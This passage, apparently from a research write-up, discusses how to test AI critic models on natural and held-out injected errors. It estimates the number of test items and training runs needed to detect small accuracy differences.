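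The main test should use natural errors that none of the injectors imitated, mixed with correct work. A second test could use errors from an injector that no critic has faced. Both tests would need many items. If critics are right about 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference requires about 7,350 items per critic. Detecting a 0.9-point difference, the size of Chen and colleagues' second-round gain, requires about 36,000. Giving every critic the same items usually lowers these numbers, but it doesn't reduce variation between training runs, so each version still needs several runs, as in Pahwa and colleagues' experiments.
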